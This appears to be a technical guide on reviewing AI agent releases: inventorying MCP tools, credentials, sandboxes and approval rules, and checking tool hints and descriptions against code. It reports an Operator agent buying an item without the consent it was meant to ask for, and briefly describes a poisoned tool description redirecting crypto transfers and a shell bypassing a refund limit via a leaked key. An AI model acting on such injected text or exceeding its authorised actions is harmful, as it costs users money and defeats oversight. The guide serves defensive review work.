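# Reviewing changes in what an AI agent can do: comparing tools and actions across versions and tagging new capabilities by risk

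## Tools, actions and side effects

An AI agent is a language model connected to other software through functions, called tools, that let it read files, query databases, send messages or place orders. Each release may add or change tools, or alter the credentials and rules that govern their use, and so change what the agent can do to the outside world. A reviewer has to find out what effects the new version can have that the old one could not, and report them to someone who can reject the release.

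Suppose a company has a support agent that answers questions about orders and can look up customers, orders and payments. A developer adds a function, `create_refund`, in perhaps a dozen lines of code. It takes a payment number and an amount and passes them to the company's payment provider. A colleague checks that the function handles errors, the amount is in the right unit and the tests pass, then reasonably accepts the code. But nobody in the code review was responsible for noticing that a customer who talks the agent into a mistake can now get money, rather than just a wrong answer.

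Companies announce such changes as routine product news. PayPal's release note for its agent tools listed "Process a Refund" between a tool that modifies subscriptions and one that retrieves refund details, each with a one-line description.

### How a tool call works

A language model only produces output, usually text. To issue a refund, for example, other software has to take part of that text and act on it. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) identifies the Model Context Protocol (MCP) as the dominant open standard for this exchange. Servers use MCP to offer tools to agents. When the current version was released in July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main developer kits.

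Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work between a host and its servers. The host is the application that runs the model, holds the conversation, forwards the tool calls and enforces the rules about consent. A server is a program, on the same machine or across the internet, that offers tools and runs them. (Inside the host sits one connector per server, which the standard calls a client. A reviewer can treat it as part of the host.) A call then goes through these steps:

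1. The host asks each server for its tools, and the server returns a definition of each one.
2. The host shows the model these definitions together with the user's request.
3. The model writes a call, which consists of a tool's name and values for its arguments: `create_refund`, payment 8841, 2,500 cents. Nothing outside the agent has changed yet.
4. The host receives the call. It may forward it at once, refuse it under a rule, or show it to the user and wait for a yes.
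5. The server checks the arguments and runs the function, using credentials that came with the request or that it holds itself. This is where the money moves.
6. The result goes back through the host to the model, which answers the user or writes another call.

At step four, the host can ask a person to approve the model's request before the payment is made. *Tools* (2026), part of the Model Context Protocol specification, recommends that a human always be able to deny a call and that applications ask for confirmation of sensitive operations. Neither is mandatory, and whoever builds the host decides what form the interaction takes. Whether a refund waits for approval therefore depends on host settings that are not in the dozen new lines. A server can also answer a call with a request for more input, and Supabase, a database company, plans to use this to have the user confirm a query that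 would delete data.

By design, the server receives only a payment number and an amount, not the whole conversation, so it cannot distinguish an honest complaint from a made-up one. Step one, listing the tools, may also need to be repeated, because a server can change its list at any time and the list may depend on the authorization that the host presents.

### The parts of a tool definition

In MCP's format, a definition of the refund tool might look like this:

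```json
{
  "name": "create_refund",
  "title": "Refund a payment",
  "description": "Refund all or part of a payment.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "payment_id": { "type": "string" },
      "amount": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1 }
    },
    "required": ["payment_id"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  },
  "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": false }
}
```

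The model uses the name to call the tool, and the title is displayed to people. The description explains in plain language what the tool does, and the model relies on it to choose a tool. The input schema specifies which arguments the tool accepts and which values each may take. The "annotations" field contains hints from the tool's author about its behaviour, in this case that the tool does more than read. The Model Context Protocol requires hosts to distrust these hints unless they trust the server. A definition may also contain an output schema, which specifies the structure of the result.

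The input schema deserves a reviewer's closest reading. `payment_id` accepts any string, so the schema does not limit the tool to the payments of the customer in the conversation. The amount has a minimum but no maximum. It is also optional, and *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) treats an omitted argument with no declared default as a value that the server decides. In that case, a server might reasonably refund the whole payment. The line `"additionalProperties": false` narrows the tool's input slightly by rejecting any argument that the schema does not name.

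The definition omits several facts that matter at least as much: the account the money comes from, the credential that opens it, and whether a person has to agree first. Some hosts keep a fuller record. *Agentao* (2026) describes software for running agents in which the host stores a read-only flag and a confirmation requirement next to each tool's name, schema and description. The operator picks a permission mode. In read-only mode the host denies every tool that does more than read, while in full-access mode it allows ordinary tools and keeps its checks for high-risk actions. The definition of `create_refund` would be identical in both modes, but the agent could not use the tool at all in read-only mode.

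### Side effects, the action surface and approval

A side effect is a change that a call makes outside the agent, such as a refund, a deleted record or a sent email. Sending data to someone else also counts, even if nothing visible changes. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that has to turn approved records into a report. The assistant can process the records locally or send them to a hosted service, which discloses them to another party. The paper points out that permission to read a document need not include permission to transmit it.

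This makes the term cover more than a simple split between reading and writing would suggest. Stein sorts tools into perception, reasoning and action tools, and found that action tools, which directly modify something outside the agent, grew from 27% to 65% of use in sixteen months. A web search is a perception tool in this scheme, but it has a side effect if the query contains a customer's name and illness, because it discloses both to the search company.

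The action surface is everything the agent can bring about, given its tools, credentials, network access and approval rules, so a list of tools alone is not enough to determine it. Stein describes three ways for ChatGPT to reach a user's Google Drive: through a dedicated Drive tool, through a browser tool if the user supplies a login, or through a code-execution tool if the user supplies an access token. In the last two cases, the login or token gives the agent access to the Drive, and the tool itself may have been available for months.

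Tool names can also hide much of what a tool can do. An earlier package listing for payments company Stripe's agent tools on npm, a JavaScript package registry, had separate entries for creating a refund, creating a coupon and updating a dispute. Today Stripe's documentation page, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, lists a single `stripe_api_write` tool for API methods that write data. The long list of supported methods includes creating a refund, with a note that it needs human confirmation, and creating a coupon, which has no such note. A reviewer who read only the tool names would miss both the methods and the confirmation note.

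The reviewer compares each new version against the baseline, which is the last approved record of the action surface. The baseline may not be the record of the version that shipped most recently. If version 6 was reviewed but version 7 shipped without review, the baseline for version 8 is still the record of version 6. Otherwise, nobody would review the changes introduced in version 7.

Approval of a call means that the call does not run until a person, outside the model, allows it. An instruction telling the model to ask first is weaker. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) recounts how OpenAI's Operator agent bought an item when the user had told it only to find the cheapest option. OpenAI had trained the agent to ask for consent before irreversible actions such as purchases. It did not ask this time, and evidently there was no other check before the purchase. A reviewer who reads "the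 agent will confirm with the user" in a release note should find out which software does the confirming.

### Three meanings of "capability"

People who write about AI use "capability" to mean at least three things, and a review can go wrong because two readers have different meanings in mind.

In evaluation research, "capability" usually means the model's skill. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition under which a system has the capability to do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". For the support agent, skill includes reading the refund policy correctly and working out the right amount.

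In a second sense, a capability is something the agent has the permission and the means to do. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing agents, is closer to this meaning when it lists "business transactions" as a capability, meaning exchanging money, services or commitments with outside parties. An agent can have this capability and be bad at it. The support agent gained it from the dozen lines, although its model was no smarter than before.

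The word "capability" also sometimes covers what the agent tends to do, for which researchers prefer "propensity". Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, show why skill and tendency need different measurements. In a standard model of skill, the probability of success on a task is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the skill, b the difficulty of the task, a the steepness of the curve, and σ an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. In this model, more skill never lowers the probability of success. For a tendency, they multiply a rising curve by a falling one, so success is likely within a band and becomes less likely on either side. Readiness to give refunds plausibly behaves like this, since an agent with too much of it pays anyone who complains and one with too little turns away customers with valid claims.

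How strong a preference a system can have and still choose correctly depends on the case. In one example, a system must choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, a faint preference for red is enough to cause the wrong choice, but if the blue pot holds $200, the system can have a much stronger preference for red and still choose correctly. The researchers measured such tendencies with deliberately easy questions, so that a wrong answer would suggest a tendency rather than a lack of skill. Their estimates from one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and skill and tendency together predicted it better than either alone.

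A release review concerns the second meaning. A reviewer can establish most of it from records (tool definitions, credentials, network rules, approval settings) without running the model. Skill and tendency show only in what the model does over many trials, so reviewers need to test its behaviour, and to test again when a new model is put behind the same tools.

Good test results cannot replace a review of an agent's permissions. An agent that issued no wrong refunds in a thousand trials can still issue one. Zhou and Zhang ask evaluators to examine both what an agent did and what unauthorized effects it could still have caused. Both matter because, in Stein's account, the model determines the tendency to misbehave and the available tools determine whether that tendency leads to harm.

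MCP uses the word "capability" in its own sense. A server "declares the tools capability" to indicate that it supports tools, so a reviewer learns almost nothing from the declaration about what those tools do.

### Why line counts and version numbers mislead

The size of a code change has little to do with what the change lets an agent do. For example, Ameur and colleagues report that in version 0.1.34 of Desktop Commander, a server that lets an agent run commands on a computer, the command tool accepted a command and a time limit and rejected any other argument. Version 0.1.35 added a `shell` argument, which could be any string and set the program that interprets the command. A company that had written rules about safe commands for one interpreter could no longer rely on them once the agent picked the interpreter.

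The last part of the version number went up by one, which followed the usual convention. Programmers use version numbers mainly to learn whether existing code will break, and every call that worked before still worked. Adding a tool doesn't break existing code either, so adding `create_refund` would count as a minor release.

Ameur and colleagues checked how often a change that keeps old calls valid also lets an agent do more. They compared successive releases in a sample of 604, from 39 packages of MCP servers, and found 1,197 cases in which a tool's input schema had changed. In 580 of these, every old call stayed valid, but 412 of the 580 also allowed something that the old schema had ruled out. Many of the 412 are probably harmless, since the count treats a new page-size setting like a new destination for data. By the researchers' own labelling, at least 76 added or widened an argument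 that decides what the tool acts on, where data goes or how the action runs. Most of the 76 came from a few servers, and the researchers do not present the figures as a rate for MCP servers in general. The figures do show that a release can be fully compatible and still give an agent more power. A long change can also look more significant than it is. In 807 further cases only a tool's title or description had changed, and a rewritten description can fill a screen without adding an argument.

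An agent can gain capabilities without any change to its code. A new key can give an existing tool access to a second account, and an operator can switch a host from read-only to full access on a settings page. Stripe tells users of its plugin that they will get its "latest capabilities without configuration or maintenance". This is convenient, but it also means that the agent's own code repository may show no change when the agent gains a capability.

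The reviewer first lists everything the agent can do and checks what each tool actually does. The reviewer then compares the results with the baseline, decides which differences are new capabilities, and tags each by the kind of consequence it could have. A short summary goes to the person who can approve, limit or refuse the release.

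## Listing everything the agent can do

An inventory is a written record of everything an agent can do. Once someone approves it, it becomes the baseline for the next release. Gaps in it can last a long time, because a tool that the reviewer's method misses in both versions won't show up as a difference.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) defines a tool invocation as any request from the model that makes an outside system do something with information, even if the system only reads it. That definition is broad enough for the inventory, which should include read-only tools because they supply data that another tool could send away.

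### Four places to look

The facts a reviewer needs are in four places, which different people often look after.

1. Tool definitions. Ask each MCP server for its tools and save the whole response, including schemas and hints. Collect any OpenAPI files, which describe a web service's operations in a machine-readable form and can serve as a source of tools. Then search the agent's own code for functions that it registers with the model directly, because no server will list those. In *Agentao*, the host's registry also holds plugins, skills (packaged instructions and scripts) and wrappers that call other agents. Each of these needs an entry.
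2. Access. List every credential that the agent or its servers can use, the account it opens, and its scopes, meaning the operations it permits. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) points out that agents in the cloud often inherit keys and certificates from environment variables or mounted files.
3. Surroundings. Write down which network addresses the agent's processes can reach, which file paths they can read or change, and what the sandbox (the restricted environment they run in) forbids. Include databases and folders that the agent shares with other programs.
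4. Control. Record which calls need approval, any spending limits, scheduled runs, and other agents that this one can call. A scheduled run needs its own line because a job that starts at three in the morning may have nobody to ask. For another agent, link to that agent's inventory.

An agent may not have access to every tool a server offers. Agentic AI Foundation describes how GitHub's agentic workflows run the company's MCP server in read-only mode and use an allow-list in a gateway to decide which tools reach the agent. A separate job with its own permissions handles write operations. A reviewer who looked only at the agent's tools would miss those operations, so the list needs entries for the write job as well.

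### The fields of an entry

Each entry covers one operation, so a single tool may need many. Stripe's `stripe_api_write` would need one for every API method that the agent's key permits, since only some of the methods carry a confirmation note. For the support agent's refund tool, a completed entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tool | `create_refund`, on the company's payments server |
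| Operation | Pays back all or part of a payment |
| Target | Any payment in the company's live account; the schema does not restrict it to the current customer |
| Destination | The card or bank account that made the payment |
| Credential | The server's key for the payment provider; scopes: read payments, create refunds |
| Limit | At least one cent; no maximum in the schema and no daily total |
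| Reversibility | The agent cannot undo it; the company would have to ask the customer to pay again |
| Approval | None; the host forwards the call at once |
| Source of evidence | Saved tool list and host settings, with dates; file and line of the function; scopes from the provider's dashboard |
| Unknowns | What the provider refunds if the call omits the amount; whether the server checks who owns the payment |

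The target is what the tool acts on, and the destination is where money or data ends up. If a tool emails invoices, the invoice is the target and the email address is the destination. A reviewer needs both, because a tool that can send only one customer's invoices may still be able to send them to anyone.

Each entry should include exact evidence, because someone may have to check it months later. The scanner in *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (2026) attaches a file name, a line number and the matching evidence to each thing it detects in code. For a setting, the evidence can be a dated export.

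The last field keeps a gap in the reviewer's knowledge from being mistaken for evidence that the tool is safe. *ACaM* (Santra, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that works out from an agent's source code what the agent can access and send elsewhere. The program marks any code it cannot resolve as UNKNOWN rather than safe. Reviewers should do the same, because a blank limit field could mean either that the tool has no limit or that nobody checked.

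### Shells, browsers and HTTP tools

Some tools have no finite list of operations. A shell can run any command, a browser can fill in any form, and a generic HTTP tool can send any request to a web service. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of the source code of coding agents, describes mini-swe-agent, whose only tool is the shell program bash. The agent uses bash to read, search and edit files as well as to run programs. Listing this tool as "Runs a command" would be accurate but wouldn't tell a reviewer what the agent can do with it.

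The reviewer should record such a tool by its outer limits, meaning what the sandbox, the network rules and the credentials would let any program do from the same position. For a shell, this comes down to a few questions:

- Which files can it read, change or delete?
- Which network addresses can it reach?
- Which credentials can it find in environment variables, files or saved logins?
- Can it start something that keeps running after the session ends?

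Suppose two agents have an identical `run_command` tool. One runs in a container with a copy of a code repository, no network connection and no keys, so the worst it can do is ruin the copy. The other runs on a developer's laptop, with internet access and the developer's saved logins. The second agent's entry in the list has to cover everything the developer could do from the command line, such as publishing a package or deleting a cloud database.

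For a browser, the most important limit is usually the set of sites where it is logged in. For an HTTP tool, it is the set of addresses the tool may call, plus any credentials the host adds to the request. Addresses that need no login also matter, because a request can send customer data to an unknown party's server.

A general-purpose tool can also bypass the limits in other entries. Suppose the refund function rejects anything above $50, but a shell on the same machine can read the payment provider's key. The agent could use that key to send its own request to the provider and refund more. Before relying on a limit in a tool's code, the reviewer should check whether another tool can bypass it.

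The outer limits on what an agent can do may be adjustable. *Inside the Scaffold* reports that Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, has one tool that lets the model request wider sandbox access during a session and another that searches for more tools. Its inventory should include the widest access a request can obtain, who or what grants it, and every tool the search can return.

The inventory records everything the agent could do, so it can seem exaggerated, because an agent with a shell will do only a tiny fraction of what the shell allows. Testing is needed to find out which actions are likely. If an entry comes out as "anything on this laptop", the remedy is to tighten the sandbox, since softening the wording would not change what the shell can do.

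### AgentBound's permissions and manifests

An outer limit on what an agent can do is worth recording only if something enforces it. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes, in a fixed vocabulary of permissions, what an MCP server may use, then runs the server in a container that blocks everything else.

They derived the vocabulary from Android, where an app has to list the permissions it needs. They collected 16 uses of AI agents from 11 papers, broke each use into technical actions, and matched each action to the nearest Android permission. Fetching a web page, for example, became `INTERNET`. Because agents with MCP servers mostly run on desktop computers, they then compared the result with the permission system in macOS. They dropped permissions for phone hardware such as body sensors, merged precise and approximate location, and added permissions for environment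 variables, processes and the clipboard, which desktop programs need. The resulting permissions have names such as `mcp.ac.filesystem.read` and `mcp.ac.network.client`.

Each server comes with a manifest, a short file that describes the server and lists its permissions. These permissions are general, so the user must approve specific ones when the server runs, such as read access to one folder or contact with one web address. The container starts with no privileges and receives only the approved folders, environment variables and addresses. If the agent requests a kind of access the manifest does not include, the system aborts the run. This protection adds a few tenths of a second at startup and less than a millisecond per operation.

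The researchers had language models write manifests for 296 popular servers from their code and documentation. About 83% of the manifests included outgoing network access, 80% reading environment variables, and 74% reading files. The paper reports an accuracy of 80.9%, but this is based on few responses. The researchers asked the developers of 96 servers to check their manifests, and about three quarters did not reply. The reported percentages work out to 17 acceptances and 4 rejections, or about 81% accepted.

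A more informative test compared the automatic manifests with ones that two of the researchers wrote by hand for 48 servers. The two versions were identical for 28 servers. The other 20 had 29 differences in total, and in 23 of these the language models had left out a permission that the researchers included. Omissions are the worse kind of error in an inventory, because a reader can question an extra permission but won't see a missing one.

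In security tests, the container stopped a server from sending out a private login key. It also blocked a malicious Google Maps server that switched its requests to a different address. It could not stop attacks that stayed within permitted access. In one of these, the description of a clock tool led the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers that it made through another server. The container also installs the server's package before it restricts the network, so code that runs during installation is not subject to the address list.

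A more basic limitation for someone reviewing a release is that the vocabulary describes computer resources and has no permission for paying someone or sending a person a message. The refund server and a server that looks up the weather through a paid service both need outgoing network access and a key from an environment variable, so their permission lists could be identical. A manifest can therefore supply the surroundings part of an inventory, but the operation and target have to come from elsewhere. A container on the company's machine also can't confine a server that another company runs. The credential's scopes and the data the agent sends set the outer limits for that server.

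### What each method misses

A reviewer can find tools by reading code or querying the running server, and can record traffic to see what the tools do. *MCP-SandboxScan* (Tan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) used all three methods on 100 popular repositories connected with MCP. Only 35 started and completed a basic scan. Many of the others failed to build or start, in some cases because they needed credentials. Reading source code recovered tools from 36 more. Where a server did return a list, the list was the better record, since all 539 listed tools had descriptions, compared with 377 of the 588 recovered from code. A company should have less trouble starting its own servers than the researchers had starting other people's.

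Programs that search code for tools have trouble because tools can be registered in many ways. Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, needed 56 patterns to extract 1.3 million tools from projects in seven languages, and about one project in nine was in some other language. They had to search the code because MCP server marketplaces rarely list individual tools. The scanner in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) cannot correctly extract tools that a program adds in a loop, and *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) left out servers that register tools in non-standard ways.

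How well a code analyser works can depend heavily on the programming language. In *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026), an analyser detected problems in both of the deliberately vulnerable Python servers in a test set, but in none of the seven JavaScript ones, because it could not parse their code properly. Running the servers exposed the problems in all seven. A person can often read code that a scanner cannot follow, such as a loop or a language the scanner does not support, but only if the company has the code. Santra and colleagues exclude remote components from their analysis for this reason, along with code that modifies itself or assembles its behaviour as it runs. When a tool's code cannot be read, the reviewer can treat the tool like a shell and record the outer limits of what it can do.

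Asking the server avoids these problems, but the response contains only definitions. It does not show what a function does when called, and it omits any tools that the agent's own code registers.

Recorded traffic shows actual behaviour, but only for the calls that somebody made. Tan and colleagues compared the network access suggested by tool definitions with the activity they observed in 33 servers. In 5 servers, the definitions suggested network access and the test found evidence of it. In 14, the definitions suggested access but the test found none. In 4, the test found evidence of network activity that the definitions had not suggested, including a desktop configuration tool that tried to contact an outside host. The remaining 10 showed neither.

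For safety, the researchers also skipped tools whose names or descriptions suggested actions such as deleting, writing or deploying. Reviewers face the same difficulty, because nobody wants to call the tools with the most serious effects just to test them. A test account with fake money solves this for refunds, but not for every tool.

It makes sense to start with the server's list, read the code to identify each operation and its target, and then search the traffic for destinations that were not evident from either the list or the code.

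### Tools that appear later

Even a complete list may be correct only at a particular time and for a particular login. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes servers that offer new tools after the user grants a permission, opens a particular type of file or loads a plugin from an outside registry.

The July 2026 version of MCP makes such changes somewhat easier to follow. Its list of changes (Model Context Protocol, 2026) specifies that the tool list no longer varies between connections, although it can still differ between logins. The Model Context Protocol announcement adds that servers now return tools in a consistent order and indicate how long a host may reuse the list. Hosts receive notice of changes only if they subscribe, so a reviewer should check whether the host subscribes.

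To find hidden tools, the reviewer should request the tool list with every login the agent uses, before and after granting any optional permission, and save each response. If a tool appears only for administrators, its entry should record that condition, so the reviewer will know which tools the agent gains if someone later gives it an administrator's login.

Some servers generate tools from data. For example, a server might create one tool for each database table, so adding a table also adds a tool without any change to the server's code. The inventory then needs to list the current tools, the rule that creates them, and the people who can change the data. Otherwise a colleague who adds a table for an unrelated purpose could give the agent access to it without anyone noticing.

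### A completeness check

A reviewer can test an inventory by starting from things that should each lead to an entry:

1. Take every credential in the agent's environment and in the company's store of keys for it. If no entry uses a credential, either a tool is missing or the agent has access that it does not need.
2. Take the tool names from the last month's call logs and the destinations from the network logs, and look up each one.
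3. Match every tool on the saved server lists, and every function that the agent's code registers, to an entry.
4. Choose one server, preferably one that generates its tools, and ask someone who did not prepare the inventory to list its tools by hand.
5. In a test copy of the agent, register a harmless tool by each method that the developers use, then repeat the collection. If the harmless tool does not turn up, a dangerous one added in the same way would not either.

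Making the list by hand is worth the effort. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) checked their rule-based extractor against full lists for 40 repositories and found that it had left 83% of the destructive tools unflagged, often because the tools came from framework wrappers or tables.

Anything left over needs an entry before the comparison with the baseline begins, even if most of its fields are UNKNOWN.

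## Checking what each tool does against what it claims

Much of a new inventory comes from tool definitions, so it repeats what the tools' developers wrote. Those developers may have left out an effect that seemed unimportant, or changed the code without updating the description. Before comparing versions, the reviewer needs to know which entries are supported by evidence beyond the developer's description.

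### The four hints

The shortest claims in a definition are the hints. MCP has had four of them since March 2025, each either true or false:

| Hint | Meaning if true | Value if omitted | What a host might do if true |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | false | Skip the confirmation |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may destroy something, rather than only add to it | true | Show a warning first |
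| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | false | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside parties or systems | true | Check the output for untrusted content |

In the Model Context Protocol, the destructive and idempotent hints apply only to tools that are not read-only. If an author sets no hints, the defaults are cautious, and a host should assume that the tool changes things, may destroy data, is unsafe to repeat and reaches outside parties. The line `"readOnlyHint": false` in the definition of `create_refund` therefore only restates the default.

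Even an honest tool author can have trouble choosing the values. A refund adds a record at the payment provider and deletes nothing, so the author could defend setting `destructiveHint` to false. But Yao and colleagues count any tool that can move money as destructive, which would include a refund tool. "Outside" is also vague. It could mean beyond the company's network or beyond the local machine. A read-only tool, such as a web search, can also disclose data.

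The hints omit some facts that a reviewer needs. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, point out that the hints do not cover whether anyone can undo an action, or how to find out whether a timed-out call took effect.

### The dispute over untrusted hints

When MCP's developers first discussed the hints, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of its creators, asked how a host could use a hint it could not trust. Basil Hosmer argued that hosts should ignore every hint from an untrusted server. Model Context Protocol recounts that the developers compromised by letting each host weight a hint according to the information it has about the server. The documentation for developers in Model Context Protocol's *ToolAnnotationsSchema* is stricter and states that hosts should never base decisions about tool use on hints from untrusted servers.

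Supporters of hints can point out that many servers are run by known parties. A company that runs its own servers, for example, knows who wrote the hints and can use them to decide which calls need confirmation. Software that enforces a policy can also check a hint against other signals, so the hint doesn't need to be perfectly reliable.

The cautious defaults could help a lot even with little trust in the hints. Yao and colleagues paired a sample of destructive tools with 25 applications, many of which don't use hints, and found that in 60.7% of the pairs the default settings let the call go ahead without a person's approval. They calculate that this share would fall to 5.4% if every application asked before calling any tool not marked read-only or non-destructive. But users would have to answer many more questions. For tools that looked destructive but were not, the share of pairs in which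 the user is asked would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

The remaining 5.4% were destructive tools that their authors had labelled safe, which supports the other side. An author can mark a tool read-only even if it deletes files, and the label gives no sign of this. Model Context Protocol acknowledges this and distinguishes hints, which inform decisions and can be useful even if some servers get them wrong, from contracts, which software enforces. If a label is valuable only when it is true, it needs to be a contract, enforced by the authorization system or the environment where the tool runs. For example, to guarantee that a tool cannot send data out, a company should block its network access. Hints also describe one tool at a time, so they cannot show what several tools make possible together.

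Whether a hint is a warning or a reassurance matters most to a reviewer. It makes sense to accept a warning such as `destructiveHint: true` whoever wrote it, since a false one leads only to an unnecessary check. A false reassurance could lead the reviewer to skip a necessary check, so it is worth looking for other evidence before accepting `readOnlyHint: true`.

### Hints in the official registry

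Trofimov and Novikov also surveyed how authors use the hints. They took a copy of MCP's official registry on 27 July 2026 and requested a list of tools from all 9,234 servers with a remote address, without calling any of the tools. More than half of the servers returned at least one tool, for a total of 98,291. The count excludes servers that users install and run on their own machines.

One publisher, listed as `io.github.pipeworx-io`, was responsible for 45.0% of the tools and had set all four hints on every one. Its effect on the totals is large:

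| Share of tools | All tools | Without that publisher |
|---|---|---|
| At least one hint | 74.0% | 52.8% |
| All four hints | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| No hints | 26.0% | 47.2% |
| Destructive hint set, but tool also marked read-only | 52.8% | 26.0% |
| Destructive hint set, and it applies | 12.9% | 11.7% |
| Declared destructive | 3.1% | 3.2% |

Tool authors had set the destructive hint on 65.8% of all tools, but they had also marked most of those tools read-only, which makes the destructive hint irrelevant. The hint applied to only 12.9% of all tools.

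Labels may also be unreliable because publishers apply them from a template. The most common combination was read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world, which appeared on 39.9% of tools. Without the largest publisher, the share drops to 7.3%, so most of these labels were probably not chosen separately for each tool. This combination is also worth a second look because a read-only tool that contacts outside parties can disclose whatever is in the request.

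Hints were rarer in another sample. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) connected to 100 popular servers from GitHub and found annotations on 325 of 1,856 tools (*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*). Only 7% of the tools had descriptions mentioning security restrictions or possible misuse.

Neither count tested whether the hints were true, but they show that searching for `destructiveHint: true` is a poor way to find dangerous tools. Yao and colleagues estimate that 70% of destructive tools have neither that hint nor any confirmation step on the server, though the range is wide (43% to 88%).

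### Mismatches between descriptions and code

Descriptions contain more detail than hints, and a reviewer can compare them with the code. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, did this for 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python. They treat the name, input schema and description together as the claim, and call a tool inconsistent if

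Φ(claimed) ≠ Φ(actual) or Ψ(actual) ⊈ Ψ(claimed),

where Φ is what the tool is for and Ψ is the set of effects it has on its surroundings. The purpose has to match exactly. Effects only have to be disclosed, so a description may warn of an effect that never occurs.

The researchers wrote a program, DCIChecker, that works in four steps:

1. It finds each tool in the source code and extracts its definition.
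2. It collects the function that runs when the agent calls the tool, along with the project's own functions that this one calls, up to three levels deep. It also lists sensitive operations such as network requests.
3. It gives the definition and the code to a language model twice. One prompt asks the model to confirm that they are consistent, and the other asks it to find an inconsistency.
4. If the two answers differ, a third prompt presents both explanations and asks the model for a decision.

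The program prompts the model twice, with the question worded differently, because the wording biases the model's answer. On 400 tools that people had checked by hand, the first prompt alone found only 47% of the real mismatches. The second found all of them, but about a fifth of the mismatches it reported were false. When the third prompt was used to settle disagreements, the program found 97% of the real mismatches, and 96% of those it reported were correct.

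The second figure is probably too high for the full collection. The researchers checked 200 tools the program flagged and 200 it did not, and found 8 false alarms and 5 missed mismatches. In the full collection, unflagged tools outnumbered flagged ones by about eight to one. If the same share of unflagged tools had mismatches there, the program missed roughly 380 mismatches and found about 83% of the total. This estimate is rough because it depends on only five missed cases.

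The program flagged 1,907 tools, which is 9.93% of the total, or 11.20% of the 17,030 tools that had a description to compare. At least one tool was inconsistent in 775 servers, or 35%. The researchers sort the mismatches into seven kinds, which they illustrate with a tool for searching local files by name:

| Kind of mismatch | Example |
|---|---|
| Undeclared function | The tool also searches cloud storage |
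| Overclaimed function | The description promises a cloud search, but the code searches only local files |
| Different function | The tool deletes the named file |
| Ambiguous description | "Process local files" could mean searching, renaming or deleting |
| Undeclared use of resources | The tool first builds an index of the whole disk |
| Undeclared change | The tool gives every user of the computer full access to the folder |
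| Undeclared disclosure | The tool uploads the search query to a remote server |

Some of these kinds of mismatch matter more than others to someone reviewing a release. Overclaiming was the most common, at 35.4% of cases, but it usually makes a task fail without letting the agent do anything new. The three kinds of undeclared side effect made up 24.8% of cases, or about 470 tools. That is 2.5% of all the tools in the study, which is a better guide than 9.93% to how often a description omits an effect. The 2.5% figure is still too low, because it excludes undeclared functions and because the researchers counted each tool only under its main kind of mismatch.

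Overclaiming matters when a tool lacks a safeguard listed in its description. One tool placed orders on a financial exchange. According to its description, the user had to approve each order first, but the code submitted orders without approval. A reviewer who copied the description into the inventory would have recorded an approval step that did not exist. Another tool was described as converting a "local PDF file" to text, but its code uploaded the file to an outside service.

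Mismatches also cluster by server. Servers with three or more inconsistent tools were about 8% of the total but contained 60% of the cases. A reviewer who finds one false description should check that server's other tools more closely.

An ordinary security scan is a poor substitute for this comparison. Semgrep, which scans code for vulnerabilities, flagged only 5 of the 197 tools with confirmed mismatches. DCIChecker is also limited because it does not run the tools and cannot detect what an outside service does with a request. The study also did not compare hints with code.

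### Static analysis with Capslock

A program can also look for effects in code without using the description. Google (2023) introduced Capslock, which does this for packages written in the programming language Go. Capslock starts from operations in Go's standard library that reach outside the program, such as opening a file, making a network connection or starting another program. It then reports every chain of calls that could lead from a package to one of these operations, including chains that pass through other people's packages. Google calls these kinds of access "capabilities". They differ from vulnerabilities because a package may have good reason to open files.

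The documentation for Google's *capslock* (2025) also describes a command, `capslock-git-diff`, that lists the capabilities added between two revisions of a package. git-pkgs has a check that fails when the code gains a capability that is not on an approved list kept in a file. Such alarms should be rare enough for a person to investigate each one, because McClintock and Dethridge report in *Bringing Capslock analysis to deps.dev* that less than 2% of package updates add a capability.

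Capslock can flag an effect that never occurs, because it assumes that any part of a function might run. Google's *Caveats* gives the example of a function that reads a file only if one of its arguments is true. Every function that calls it gets the label for file access, even if none of them ever sets that argument to true. Capslock can also miss effects, because its results apply to one build of the package. Code meant only for Windows, for example, might not appear in a report made on Linux.

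Capslock marks the places where it cannot follow the code, with separate labels for calls into code written in other languages, functions chosen while the program runs, and paths it failed to analyse. For a 2023 version of gRPC, a library for communication between programs, deps.dev's *google.golang.org/grpc* lists 139 direct calls marked "Unanalyzed", compared with 250 direct uses of the network.

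Capslock would probably not have caught the new refund tool, even on a server written in Go. The server already had network access because it contacted the payment provider to look up payments. The comparison would therefore list nothing new, even though the agent could now pay out money. Static analysis can show that a tool has gained a new kind of access, but someone still has to read the code to find out how the tool uses that access.

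### Dry runs and outbound traffic

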